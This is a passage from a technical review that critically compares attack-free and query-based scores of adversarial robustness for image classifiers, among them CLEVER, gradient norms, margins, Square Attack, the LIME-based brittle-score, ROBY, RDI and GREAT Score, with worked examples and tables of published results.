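Goodfellow's other argument, which covers this case, is that computers round every number, so no model running on one strictly meets the assumption. Units inside a network can also saturate until their gradients round to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so an evaluator who sees a high score cannot tell whether the model is robust or the method has failed.

### The reply, and what remains of the objection

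Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that evaluators should use the score with full knowledge of the model. If the model rounds its inputs, the evaluator can use backward pass differentiable approximation, as an attacker would. They added that CLEVER avoids saturation in the final softmax because it uses the raw outputs, and that its many random samples are likely to fall outside a small flat area around the image.

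They tested this on DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, with 100 images. One version reduced the colours from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the images as JPEGs. The table gives the L2 scores for three kinds of target class:

| Input | Runner-up | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| Reduced to 3 bits | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

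The scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising sharply, so the correction removes the failure that Goodfellow described. However, it does this by using the gradient of the network without the transformation, so the scores would be much the same even if the transformation gave real protection.

Goodfellow had already accepted that an evaluator who knows about the staircase can remove it. His remaining point was about masking that nobody has noticed, but the experiment covers only masking that the evaluators added themselves. Using raw outputs also doesn't fix saturated units in the earlier layers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agrees with Goodfellow about the guarantee, arguing that a statistical approximation of a lower bound isn't a lower bound.

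The original CLEVER paper contains a likely case of unnoticed masking. One of its MNIST networks uses bounded ReLUs, which stop rising above a set value and have zero gradient beyond it. With the least likely class as the target, this defence raised the average CLEVER score from 1.257 to 3.312. However, the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples at nearly the same average distance with the defence (2.349) as without it (2.377), so the defended network's average score was well above the average distance at which the attack succeeded. Weng and colleagues took the higher score as evidence that the defence worked. The flat parts of the bounded ReLU are a plausible cause of the increase, but nobody seems to have tested this.

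The 2018 reply also introduced a second-order score, for networks whose slope changes smoothly. It uses the slope b at the image itself and an estimate of the greatest curvature a, meaning the fastest rate at which the slope can change. With a lead of γ, the bound is:

r = ( −b + √(b² + 2aγ) ) / a

A lead of 1, a slope of 2 and a curvature of 6 give r = 0.33. On a small CIFAR-10 network, both versions' average scores were about a tenth to a quarter of the distance the attack found. The second-order version still estimates its maximum by random sampling, so Goodfellow's criticism also applies to it.

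*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes ready-made functions for CLEVER, which make it easy to run. A low score is a useful warning, but a high score needs to be confirmed with an attack, which already gives the evaluator a more direct measurement.

### Small gradients on unmodified images

A much simpler score takes the gradient only at the unmodified image. This needs only two passes per image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the link between small gradients and robustness by training models to have small gradients. They never showed the models an attacked image, and minimised this quantity:

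0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

L is the cross-entropy loss on the unmodified image, ε is the attacker's budget of 4/255, and σ is a constant that converts the budget to the network's pixel scale. The penalty uses the L1 norm because, for very small changes, an attacker with an L∞ budget can raise the loss by at most the budget times this norm.

The method worked well on Swin-B, an image transformer, under AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet:

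| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% |

Small gradients at the unmodified images therefore explain much of these models' robustness. Gradient norms also separate fragile models from robust ones. Three ordinarily trained ImageNet models had average norms between 2,408 and 3,892, compared with 34 to 57 for adversarially trained versions of the same architectures.

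The link is weaker among robust models. The adversarially trained Swin-B had almost four points higher robust accuracy than the best model trained with the penalty, but its average gradient was slightly larger, so ranking the two by gradient norm would put the less robust model first.

The link between gradient norm and robustness failed more seriously on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the model still classified 0.25% of the images correctly, and the average gradient norm on those images was only 0.030. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the images still classified correctly under the same attack had an average of 11.78. Judged by gradient norm, the ordinary model's remaining images would look hundreds of times safer. But AutoAttack reduced the ordinary model's robust accuracy to zero, so its tiny gradients were probably a sign of gradient masking.

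Training with the penalty also failed on ResNet-50 with ReLUs, where robust accuracy reached 6.82%. Replacing the ReLUs with GELUs, which are smooth, raised it to 30.00%. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, which makes a penalty on slopes hard to minimise. Clean accuracy with ReLUs was only 16.94%, so the model trained poorly overall, and its low robust accuracy is weak evidence about whether gradients predict robustness in a finished model.

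Gradient size may not be the only property that matters for robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B to align its gradients with the edges in each picture, without penalising gradient size, and it reached 35.02% robust accuracy.

As a score for comparing models, the norm of the loss gradient has two further drawbacks. It needs labels, because the loss does, and it depends on the scale of the outputs in a confusing way. For the linear example, the norm is the slope multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. At the point (0.5, 0.2):

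| Outputs | Slope | Probability of the wrong class | Norm of the loss gradient | Margin divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Original | 3 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 30 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Scaling the outputs in either direction makes the norm smaller, so the classifier looks more robust both times without changing a single decision.

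### When the margin alone is enough

Within a single model, every image has the same output scale. If the slope is also similar around every image, the margin alone ranks the images by robustness. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the larger margin is also further from the nearest point where the model's answer changes. For such a model, one forward pass per image is enough to rank the images.

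They prove that a cut-off on the margin can separate robust from non-robust inputs at every budget if and only if the model is margin-consistent. In the linear example, the cut-off for a budget of 0.1 is a margin of 0.3. Suppose instead that image A has a margin of 2 and a slope of 10 around it, while image B has a margin of 3 and a slope of 30. A is 0.2 from a change of answer and B is only 0.1 away, but B has the larger margin, so no cut-off can pass A and reject B.

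Limiting a model's slope doesn't guarantee that images with larger margins are farther from the decision boundary. If the slope is at most 10, an image 0.1 from the boundary can have any margin up to 1, and an image 0.2 away can have any margin up to 2. The closer image could therefore have a margin of 0.9 and the farther one a margin of 0.5, so ranking them by margin would put them in the wrong order.

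To measure consistency, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated each image's distance with the FAB attack, then compared the ranking of images by distance with their ranking by margin. They used the Kendall correlation, which is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 therefore means that the rankings agree on about 87% of pairs. The last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged as vulnerable when the margin cut-off is set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

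| Models | Number | Correlation | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, Ding and colleagues (2020) | 1 | 0.28 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, Xu and colleagues (2023) | 1 | 0.43 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, all others | 17 | 0.68–0.82 | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 13 | 0.74–0.85 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 10 | 0.66–0.80 | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 5 | 0.63–0.78 | 25–36% |

All of these models had robust training. The results don't cover ordinary models, on which nearly every image is vulnerable at the usual budgets.

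Low robustness doesn't explain the two failures, since the model of Xu and colleagues had the third-highest robust accuracy (63.89%) of the 19 CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ group. Both models were trained with methods that directly increase the distance to the boundary. This may disturb the relation between distance and margin, but two models are too few to establish it. Ngnawé and colleagues partly fixed both failures by training a small network to predict the distance using the model's internal features, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. This fix requires distance estimates for 5,000 images, which removes much of the saving.

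Margins aren't comparable between models, even when consistency is high. At the same budget of 8/255, the cut-off that catches 95% of vulnerable images was 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 model and 11.04 for another. A margin of 5 would be above the first model's cut-off but below the second's. The evaluator therefore has to attack some images on each model to find its cut-off.

Ngnawé and colleagues attack a random sample of 500 images and choose the cut-off that best reproduces the robust accuracy on that sample. They then estimate robust accuracy as the share of the 10,000 test images that the model classifies correctly with a margin above the cut-off. They can use the same sample to check whether the model is margin-consistent. The estimate was quite accurate for the consistent models and poor for the other two. If the attack fails because of gradient masking, the cut-off will be wrong too.

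This method may be only slightly more accurate than measuring robust accuracy on a random sample. With 300 attacked images, its average error was below 2 points for most of the CIFAR-10 models. Attacking 300 random images alone would give an average sampling error of about 2.3 points for a model with robust accuracy near 60%. The margins probably help by correcting for samples with unusually many easy or hard images.

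The margin is more useful for individual inputs, because a deployed model can flag a fragile decision in the same forward pass that produces it. These flags are less reliable against an attacker. The adversarial examples in Ngnawé and colleagues' test had very small margins because the FAB attack had placed them right at the boundary between two classes. An attacker whose perturbation budget allows a larger change can push the input further into the wrong class, where its margin may be large enough to avoid being flagged.

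## Scoring a model that can only be queried

CLEVER, the gradient scores and most of AutoAttack need the model's weights. An evaluator who can only send inputs and read outputs has three options: search for adversarial examples with queries, build them on another model and test whether they also work on the target model, or fit a simple function to the target model's outputs and score that function.

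All three must work without gradients. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss for every pixel value. To measure the same slopes with queries, the evaluator has to change one value at a time and see how the output changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this takes 3,073 queries, including one for the original image. An ImageNet image at the usual 224×224 pixels takes 150,529. PGD would need that many queries at every step, because it uses new slopes each time.

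### Searching with queries

Square Attack, the last of the four attacks in AutoAttack, doesn't estimate slopes at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it as a random search:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at the upper or lower limit of the perturbation budget.
2. Pick a square at a random position and move all its pixels to the upper or lower limit, choosing at random for each colour channel.
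3. Send the picture to the model. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the other classes, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the prediction changes or the queries run out, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

The first squares are 50 pixels wide on a 224×224 image with the settings Andriushchenko and colleagues used on ImageNet. An evaluator without labels can run the same search on the predicted class, which measures the stability of the prediction.

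It takes very few queries to fool an ordinary model. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every test image the model had classified correctly, using an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. For VGG-16, an older network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

Robust models take far more queries to attack than standard ones. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack brought robust accuracy down to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result of 88.13%. But it used up to 20,000 queries in each of 50 runs, or up to a million per image.

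In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) limited the attack to a more practical 1,000 queries per image and compared it with AutoAttack on robust ImageNet models at 4/255, using 5,000 images. They report the attack success rate, here the share of images on which the attack changes the prediction. The table also includes SignFlip, which uses only the predicted class, not the scores, and MI-FGSM, a version of PGD with momentum. They ran MI-FGSM on a different, ordinarily trained network, then tested the altered images on each model.

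| Model | AutoAttack | Square, 1,000 queries | SignFlip, 1,000 queries | MI-FGSM from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 0.49% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 0.56% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% | 0.37% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 0.63% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 1.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 1.68% |
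| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 1.28% |

Square Attack succeeded only 32% to 41% as often as AutoAttack, so using its results to measure robustness would greatly overestimate it. But the seven models rank in the same order under both attacks. The order of the top four is probably partly luck, since their Square results are within 0.34 points of each other and each has a sampling error of about ±0.8 points. The gap between those four and the three older networks is much too large to be due to chance.

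A failed query attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed gradient attack, mainly because each query returns little information. A thousand random squares leave most of the allowed changes untried. If the API returns only a label, the attack gets no sign that a change helped until the prediction flips. This probably explains why SignFlip found far fewer adversarial examples than Square Attack with the same number of queries.

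The vendor can also interfere with the outputs. Djilani and colleagues describe one defence that alters the scores to mislead query attacks while preserving clean accuracy, and another that adds random noise to each query. Either defence can make a query attack fail without making the underlying model more robust, and an attacker who obtains the weights can bypass both.

Query attacks have an advantage when a model masks its gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an L2 budget of 2.0 to attack the same MNIST network, which had been trained against L∞ attacks. PGD with 100 restarts left a robust accuracy of 59.8%, while one run of Square Attack left 16.7%.

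### Carrying attacks over from another model

An evaluator can also run a gradient attack on a substitute model whose weights are available, then send the resulting images to the target, using one query per image. This requires a suitable substitute. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that comparisons of query counts leave out the computation needed to train one, which is particularly high for ImageNet.

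A failure here may only mean that the substitute was too different from the target. Djilani and colleagues showed how much this matters with BASES, an attack that combines several substitutes and uses feedback from the target to adjust the weight of each:

| Target | Ordinary substitutes | Robust substitutes included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| Robust Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

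The gap between the two targets is 80 points with ordinary substitutes and about 5 points when robust ones are added. In a separate measurement, Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of robust targets are closer in direction to those of robust substitutes than to those of ordinary ones, even across quite different architectures. An evaluator who doesn't know how the vendor trained the model should therefore use both kinds of substitute and count an image as broken if either attack succeeds.

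Rankings based on transferred attacks can also be badly wrong. MixedNUTS has a robust accuracy of 58.50% on RobustBench, against 25.32% for the ResNet-18 in the first table. Yet transferred MI-FGSM fooled MixedNUTS on 2.03% of images and ResNet-18 on only 1.28%. Djilani and colleagues suggest that MixedNUTS is vulnerable to attacks built on ordinary substitutes because one of its two classifiers had only ordinary training. Both rates are also so low that they are a poor basis for ranking models.

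### The brittle-score

Some scores need neither an attack nor the model's weights. *SPADE* (2021) presents one, a spectral score for black-box models. Vora and Samala's brittle-score is simpler and relies on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a 2016 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that shows which parts of an input led to a prediction.

LIME assumes that a complicated model behaves almost linearly near any one input. For each input xᵢ, it samples k points nearby, sends them to the model and fits a linear function to the outputs by regression. The fitted weights wᵢ indicate how much each part of the input matters. The brittle-score is their average absolute size over n inputs with d dimensions each:

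brittle-score = (1 / nd) · Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁

For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1), LIME would recover both weights from a few queries, and the score would be (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The calculation uses no labels, gradients or adversarial examples, so it avoids the three objections to robust accuracy that Vora and Samala started from.

They hypothesize that, of any two models tested on the same data, the one with the lower brittle-score has the higher robust accuracy. They reason that small changes to the input should barely change a robust model's output, so its gradient should be small, and that LIME's weights can stand in for the gradient. They warn that a score means nothing by itself and that scores from different datasets aren't comparable.

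### Results on MNIST and RobustBench

Vora and Samala began with three small network designs for MNIST: one with two fully connected layers, and two convolutional networks with three and five layers. They trained each design once normally and once on PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, then computed the score on 1,000 unmodified images. The attack-trained version had the lower score in all three pairs.

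This is an easy test because it only checks whether the score distinguishes an ordinary network from an adversarially trained one. The perturbation budget used in training was also small for MNIST, about a tenth of the usual 0.3.

They then tested 15 published models, taking each model's robust accuracy from RobustBench. They used 3,000 images for each CIFAR model and 100 for each ImageNet model, with 1,000 queries per image. The first model in each group is undefended.

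| Dataset | Robust accuracy | Brittle-score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.6028 |
| | 41.44% | 0.5984 |
| | 49.25% | 0.5962 |
| | 56.17% | 0.5960 |
| | 60.27% | 0.5960 |
| | 66.56% | 0.5956 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.95% | 0.6073 |
| | 18.95% | 0.6012 |
| | 28.50% | 0.5992 |
| | 30.03% | 0.5984 |
| | 36.88% | 0.5977 |
| ImageNet | 0% | 0.74341 |
| | 26.24% | 0.74314 |
| | 29.22% | 0.74312 |
| | 38.14% | 0.74309 |

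The order is surprisingly good. No pair of models is in the wrong order, and the only failure is the tie at 0.5960. If the score were unrelated to robustness among the defended models, the chance of an order this good on all three datasets would be about 1 in 8,600. So I doubt this is a coincidence, unless the choice of models helped, and Vora and Samala don't explain how they chose them from the leaderboard.

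The differences in brittle-score are tiny, though. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rises from zero to 66.56% while the score falls by only 1.2%. The models with 56.17% and 60.27% robust accuracy have the same score to four decimal places, although a buyer would care about that four-point gap. On ImageNet, the three defended models span 12 points of robust accuracy but only 0.00005 in score.

Vora and Samala give no error bars. Their ImageNet scores come from 100 images, and the smallest gap between neighbouring models is 0.00002. Even if both models were scored on the same images, a 95% interval for that gap would exclude zero only if the standard deviation of the difference across images was below about 0.0001, or 0.014% of the score. Such a small spread is possible but would need checking.

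LIME's random sampling adds further noise. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) reports that LIME's explanations of image classifiers become more consistent as the number of queries rises, so two runs of 1,000 queries each may give different weights. Computing each score with several random seeds would show whether this noise is larger than the gaps between models.

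A search of preprints from 2023 to 2026 found no replication or follow-up. It may have missed work published elsewhere, but the evidence for the score so far seems to come only from these 15 models and the three MNIST pairs.

### Whether the weights measure the slope

The formula divides by d, the number of input dimensions, which suggests one weight for each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image would then have 3,072 weights to fit to only 1,000 sampled outputs, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly.

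Suppose LIME queries the linear classifier with one sample, in which both coordinates rise by 1. The output rises by 1, which fits the true weights (2, −1) but also (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). LIME normally uses ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, so it would choose weights close to (0.5, 0.5). The score would then be about 0.5 instead of 1.5.

A ranking of models can still be correct with too few samples. If the model is linear and the samples point in random directions, the smallest weights that fit k samples in d input dimensions keep on average k/d of the gradient's squared length. With 1,000 samples, that is about 33% on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on ImageNet. Every model loses roughly the same share, so a steeper model should still get larger weights. But real networks aren't linear, and the fit recovers very little of the gradient on ImageNet.

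The standard image version of LIME avoids the shortage of samples by working with patches of the picture instead of individual pixels. As Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, it divides the picture into about 100 patches of similar colour, called superpixels. In each of 1,000 samples, it switches each patch off with a probability of one half, replacing its pixels with the patch's average colour. These samples are plenty to fit one weight per patch, and LIME gives more influence to those that keep more of the picture.

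However, these weights no longer describe small changes, because on average half the patches in a sample are flat blocks of colour, which can be far outside a budget of 8/255. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if every sample counts equally, a patch's weight is the average output with the patch present minus the average output with it absent. For smooth models, they found the weights resemble integrated gradients, which add up slopes along the whole path from the blanked-out picture to the original.

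This can hide the sensitivity that an attacker would use. Take a patch of two pixels and a model whose output is 2a − b, where a and b are their brightnesses:

| Patch (a, b) | Output | Output with average colour | Change | Slope under an L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

The attacker can move the output equally far in both cases, but LIME would give the second patch a weight of zero because replacing it changes nothing. A model that is very sensitive in plain areas such as sky could therefore get a good score.

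Vora and Samala don't say whether they sampled pixels or patches. Their formula suggests pixels, but the explanations they show are coloured regions, which suggests patches.

Whichever they used, the published scores don't behave like slopes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that loss gradients were at least 40 times as large in ordinary ImageNet models as in adversarially trained ones, but the brittle-scores of ordinary and defended ImageNet models differ by only about 0.04%. The two measurements used different models and different gradients, but those differences can hardly explain such a large disagreement.

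The scores are also oddly large. If 0.5956 were the average slope of a probability for each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel value by the full budget of 8/255 could move the probability by about 57 under a linear approximation, but a probability can't move by more than 1. Most of the score is nearly the same for every model and may come from the fitting procedure rather than the model. The small remainder seems to follow robustness on these 15 models, but the gradient argument doesn't explain why. Differences in output scale could contribute, since smaller outputs lower the score without making a model more robust.

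### What the score costs next to an attack

The brittle-score takes 1,000 forward passes per image, which is 25 times the 40 passes of a 20-step PGD run and about a tenth of AutoAttack's worst case. Scoring one CIFAR-10 model on 3,000 images took three million queries.

An evaluator with the weights can run PGD on the model's own predictions, which also needs no labels and bounds stability directly with much less computation. For an evaluator limited to queries, the natural alternative is Square Attack. With a limit of 1,000 queries per image, it never uses more queries than the brittle-score, and it often uses far fewer because it stops when it succeeds, while LIME uses all its queries on every image. Square Attack also separated the ResNets in the first table by one to five points, and its successes are adversarial examples that anyone can check.

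The brittle-score might still help if the API allows only harmless-looking pictures, or if Square Attack fails on almost every image for both models. An evaluator would first need to show, with a test, that the score tells models apart in those conditions.

### A model built to fool LIME

A vendor who knows buyers will use the brittle-score can prepare for it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that LIME's sampled points are often easy to tell apart from real data. They trained a random forest to recognise the sampled points, then built a model that used one rule for real inputs and another for suspected samples.

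Slack and colleagues tested this on three tables of personal data, covering criminal defendants, crime in US communities and loan applicants. The rule for real inputs relied entirely on race or sex, while the rule for LIME's samples used unrelated features. They report that LIME didn't flag race or sex as important for any test case.

They did not try images, but the trick could be easier there, because a photograph with half its patches replaced by flat colour looks very different from an ordinary one. If a model gave the same output for every such picture, all the outputs LIME used would be identical, except the one for the unmodified picture if LIME includes it. The weights and the brittle-score would then be close to zero, even though the model would be as easy to attack as before on normal pictures.

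*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) proposes using a generative model to make the sampled points more realistic, and reports that this detects biased behaviour more accurately than ordinary LIME. That work also used tabular data. An evaluator could look for the trick in an image model by replacing a few patches of a picture, then gradually more, and checking whether the outputs change abruptly.

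## Scores from feature clusters, generated images and untrained networks

CLEVER and the brittle-score need at least a thousand passes per image because they sample the model at many points around each image. Other attack-free scores need far fewer. ROBY and RDI measure how an image classifier groups images internally, GREAT Score averages the classifier's confidence on generated images, and zero-cost proxies score a network's design before training.

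### Distances between feature clusters

Before its final layer, a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. If images of one class have similar features and the classes lie far apart, most images should be a long way from the boundary between classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, built a score on this idea, and Jin and colleagues published a journal version in 2022. Group the images by predicted class, and write c_k for the average features of class k and s_k for the average distance of its images from c_k. Then:

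ROBY = average over all pairs of classes i and j of ( s_i + s_j − ‖c_i − c_j‖ )

A lower value should mean a more robust model. One of the published equations gives the spread s_k the opposite sign, but the accompanying algorithm uses the form shown here. Chen and colleagues also rescale the distances, because different models produce features on different scales.

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, object that this rescaling uses each model's own smallest and largest distances, so the results aren't comparable between models. Their score is a ratio and needs no rescaling. With c₀ for the average of the class centres:

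IntraD = average over classes of s_k

InterD = average over classes of ‖c_k − c₀‖

RDI = ( InterD − IntraD ) / max( InterD, IntraD )

RDI lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value should mean a more robust model. Neither score needs labels, gradients or a second model, but the evaluator needs access to the features.

Suppose each image has a single feature, with values 1 and 3 for the two images in class A and 7 and 9 for the two in class B. The class centres are 2 and 8, and every image is 1 away from its centre. ROBY before rescaling is 1 + 1 − 6 = −4. The average of the centres is 5, so InterD is 3 and RDI is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Multiplying all the features by ten changes the ROBY value to −40 but leaves RDI at 0.67.

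### Why tight clusters can still be fragile

Both scores use only unmodified images, so they don't measure how fast the features change when an attacker alters an image. The margin-over-slope bound depends on that rate as well as on the distance to the boundary.

Suppose each image in the example is one pixel, with brightness 0.1 and 0.3 for class A and 0.7 and 0.9 for class B. Model P's feature is the brightness times ten. Model Q gives the same features for these four images, but its feature rises from 3 to 7 as the brightness goes from 0.30 to 0.32. Both models switch from predicting A to predicting B when the feature reaches 5.

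| | ROBY | RDI | Change that flips the image at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | −4 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Model Q | −4 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Well-separated features therefore don't imply resistance to a worst-case change. The scores could still rank real models correctly if those models had similar slopes, but we can only find that out by experiment.

### How ROBY and RDI did against attacks

Chen and colleagues trained ten undefended networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD. The Pearson correlation between ROBY and the attack success rate was 0.89 to 0.98, and ROBY ranked all ten networks correctly on every dataset. This ranking is surprisingly good, because three of the CIFAR-10 networks had success rates within 0.11 percentage points of each other, or 11 images in 10,000, and even an excellent measure could easily swap them.

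Song and colleagues tested six or seven undefended networks on each of five image datasets, and five speech-recognition networks. RDI also ranked every group perfectly. For ROBY, their published figures give these rank correlations with the attack success rate, where Chen and colleagues' results would lead us to expect 1:

| Dataset | Rank correlation of ROBY |
|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.20 |
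| CIFAR-10 | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.54 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.75 |

Song and colleagues tested only six networks and were promoting a rival score. Even so, ROBY ranked networks perfectly by robustness in its inventors' tests, but its scores had almost no relation to robustness on three datasets when another team trained the networks and ran the code. RDI's perfect ranking also comes from its own inventors, so it deserves the same caution. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy alone ranks the six networks in the same order as RDI.

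The attacks in these tests were also weak. On MNIST, Song and colleagues' undefended ResNet-101 kept 49% accuracy after 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3, while a single-step attack cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network to 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 0.0025, so it could use only a quarter of its budget of 0.1. Square Attack beat PGD on all twelve MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which is another sign that PGD was too weak.

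This may have made both scores look better than they are. A network with tight clusters that are far apart tends to give very confident outputs, which can cause gradient masking. Some of the networks with good scores may therefore have been hard for PGD to attack without being robust, a possibility neither paper tests.

Adversarially trained networks are a harder case for ROBY. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training changed ResNet-101's score only from 0.2088 to 0.2061 and made MobileNetV2's slightly worse, while scores for the undefended networks ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. The undefended ResNet-101 has a better ROBY score than nine of the ten adversarially trained networks. A strong attack at the usual budget would almost certainly reverse that order. Song and colleagues report that RDI rose after adversarial training in almost every case. Neither team published attack results for the adversarially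 trained networks, so nobody can check the ranking among them.

These scores save time because each takes one forward pass per image, while 40 steps of PGD take 80 passes. Chen and colleagues measured 0.19 seconds for ROBY on MNIST and 16 seconds for PGD, a ratio of 85. Song and colleagues measured averages of 4.4 seconds for RDI and 133 seconds for PGD. ROBY slows down when there are many classes because it compares every pair of classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ROBY took 220 seconds and RDI took 9.

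### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *GREAT Score*, return to the margin but compute it on images from a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling those it learned from. The procedure for each image is:

1. Pick a class c at random and have the generator draw an image of it.
2. Run the classifier once and convert its outputs to numbers f between 0 and 1.
3. Record g = √(π/2) · max( f_c − highest f of any other class, 0 ).

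GREAT Score is the average of g, usually over 500 images. For each image the classifier gets right, g is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the gap between its confidence in the right class and in the runner-up. If it gives 0.8 to the right class and 0.1 to the runner-up, g is 1.25 × 0.7, or about 0.88. When the classifier is wrong, g is zero, so scores range from zero to about 1.25.

The class in step 1 serves as the label, so the evaluator needs no labelled pictures and doesn't have to send private ones to a vendor. Query access is enough if the API returns a score for every class. But the label is wrong if the generator produces the wrong object. If the evaluator asks for a car and the generator produces a truck, a classifier that correctly classifies the image as a truck gets a score of zero for it.

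Generated images may also be easier than real ones. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 500 of them for 17 CIFAR-10 models, and every model's robust accuracy was 5 to 14 points higher than on the real test set. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.73, so the models ranked in a different order on the generated images.

### The guarantee and a counterexample

Li and colleagues present GREAT Score as a certified lower bound on an average distance over generated images. The distance for each image is the smallest change, measured in the L2 norm, that alters the classifier's answer, or zero if the answer is already wrong. Their theorem assumes that the generator starts from Gaussian random numbers and that the classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and it covers only the L2 norm.

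The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) contradicts this. At the point (0.5, 0.2) its score is 0.8, which the usual conversion turns into outputs of 0.69 and 0.31. So g = 1.25 × 0.38 = 0.48, but the nearest point where the answer changes is only 0.36 away. A generator that drew only points very close to this one would produce the same contradiction in the average. Multiplying the classifier's score by ten widens the gap, raising g to 1.25 while the distance stays at 0.36.

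The proof seems to go wrong where it limits the slope. It uses a result about functions averaged over Gaussian noise in their input: the average changes by at most √(2/π), or 0.80, per unit of change in that input. In GREAT Score, the noise goes into the generator, so the result limits how fast the average margin changes as the generator's random numbers shift. It doesn't limit how fast the margin changes when an attacker alters the pixels.

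The experiments don't reveal the problem. On 20 generated images for one model, g was always below the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack found, and the average score was below the average attack distance for all 17 models. But these models all had robust training, and their average attack distances were between 1.08 and 1.94, so a score that can't exceed 1.25 would usually be below them anyway.

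A second theorem gives the number of images needed for a reliable average:

n ≥ 32e · log(2/δ) / ε²

Here ε is the allowed error, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and e is about 2.718. With 500 images and δ = 5%, ε is about 0.8, which is most of the scale. But the formula is very conservative. An ordinary 95% interval for 500 images would be at most about ±0.06.

### What calibration does to the ranking

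The scale of a model's outputs affects GREAT Score as strongly as it affects any margin. Li and colleagues try to correct for this by dividing the outputs by a number, called the temperature, during the conversion to the 0-to-1 range. They tried four conversions on the 17 CIFAR-10 models and compared the resulting rankings with RobustBench's L2 ranking at a budget of 0.5:

| Conversion of the outputs | Rank correlation with RobustBench |
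|---|---|
| Softmax with a temperature | −0.50 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid with a temperature | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid with a temperature | 0.71 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax with a temperature | 0.90 |

Softmax makes a model's outputs add up to 1, while sigmoid converts each output separately. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.66 with a plain sigmoid and no calibration, but the correlation calculated from the scores in their table is 0.62.

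The headline figure of 0.90 depends on an attack. To choose the temperature, Li and colleagues ran 200 iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack on every generated image, then searched up to 200,000 temperatures for the one whose ranking best matched the attack distances. They used the same 17 models for this search and for the final ranking. The calibrated score did better than the attack distances alone, which have a rank correlation of 0.75 with RobustBench, calculated from the published figures. But with four conversions and so many temperatures to choose from, a good result on 17 models could easily be partly luck. A fair test would choose the conversion and temperature using some models, then rank different ones.

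Calibration also pushes the scores together. Nine of the 17 models end up between 1.199 and 1.216, close to the maximum of 1.25.

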